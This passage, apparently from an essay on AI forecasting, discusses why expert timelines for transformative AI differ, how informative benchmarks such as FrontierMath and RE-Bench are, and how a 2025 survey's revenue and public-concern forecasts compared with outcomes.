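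An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. It is hard to see how technical progress could account for the 69 years between the two forecast dates. The wording may have made people think of different obstacles, such as the human side of particular jobs. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who quotes only one of the dates leaves out a larger difference than any of METR's modelling choices produced.

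### Slow progress or unconvincing benchmarks?

The 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed used the AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence, and half the respondents expected it by 2030. They were mostly readers of the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran the survey, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Their predictions were slightly less accurate than the others', but the difference could easily be chance.

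A person can expect transformative AI to be far away for two reasons. They may think benchmark scores will rise slowly, which means a larger *d* in the formula at the start of this section. Or they may think scores will rise quickly but be weak evidence of how close transformative AI is, which means the required level *L* is very high or no level would be enough. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmarks are about progress towards AGI.

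The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, which should have changed the mind of anyone who expected slow gains in 2025. But someone who doubts benchmarks could have predicted that rise and still expect advanced AI to be a long way off. The same goes for RE-Bench, where the best score passed the human baseline, because its problems have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once. Epoch AI itself doesn't take the score to mean that AI research can now be automated.

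Evidence from outside the benchmarks is more likely to persuade a doubter, but the survey's evidence is mixed. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. But even if respondents had started from a more accurate $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple in a year, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Customers clearly found more to pay for than even these optimistic forecasters expected, although revenue can rise for reasons other than capability. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to call it the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.
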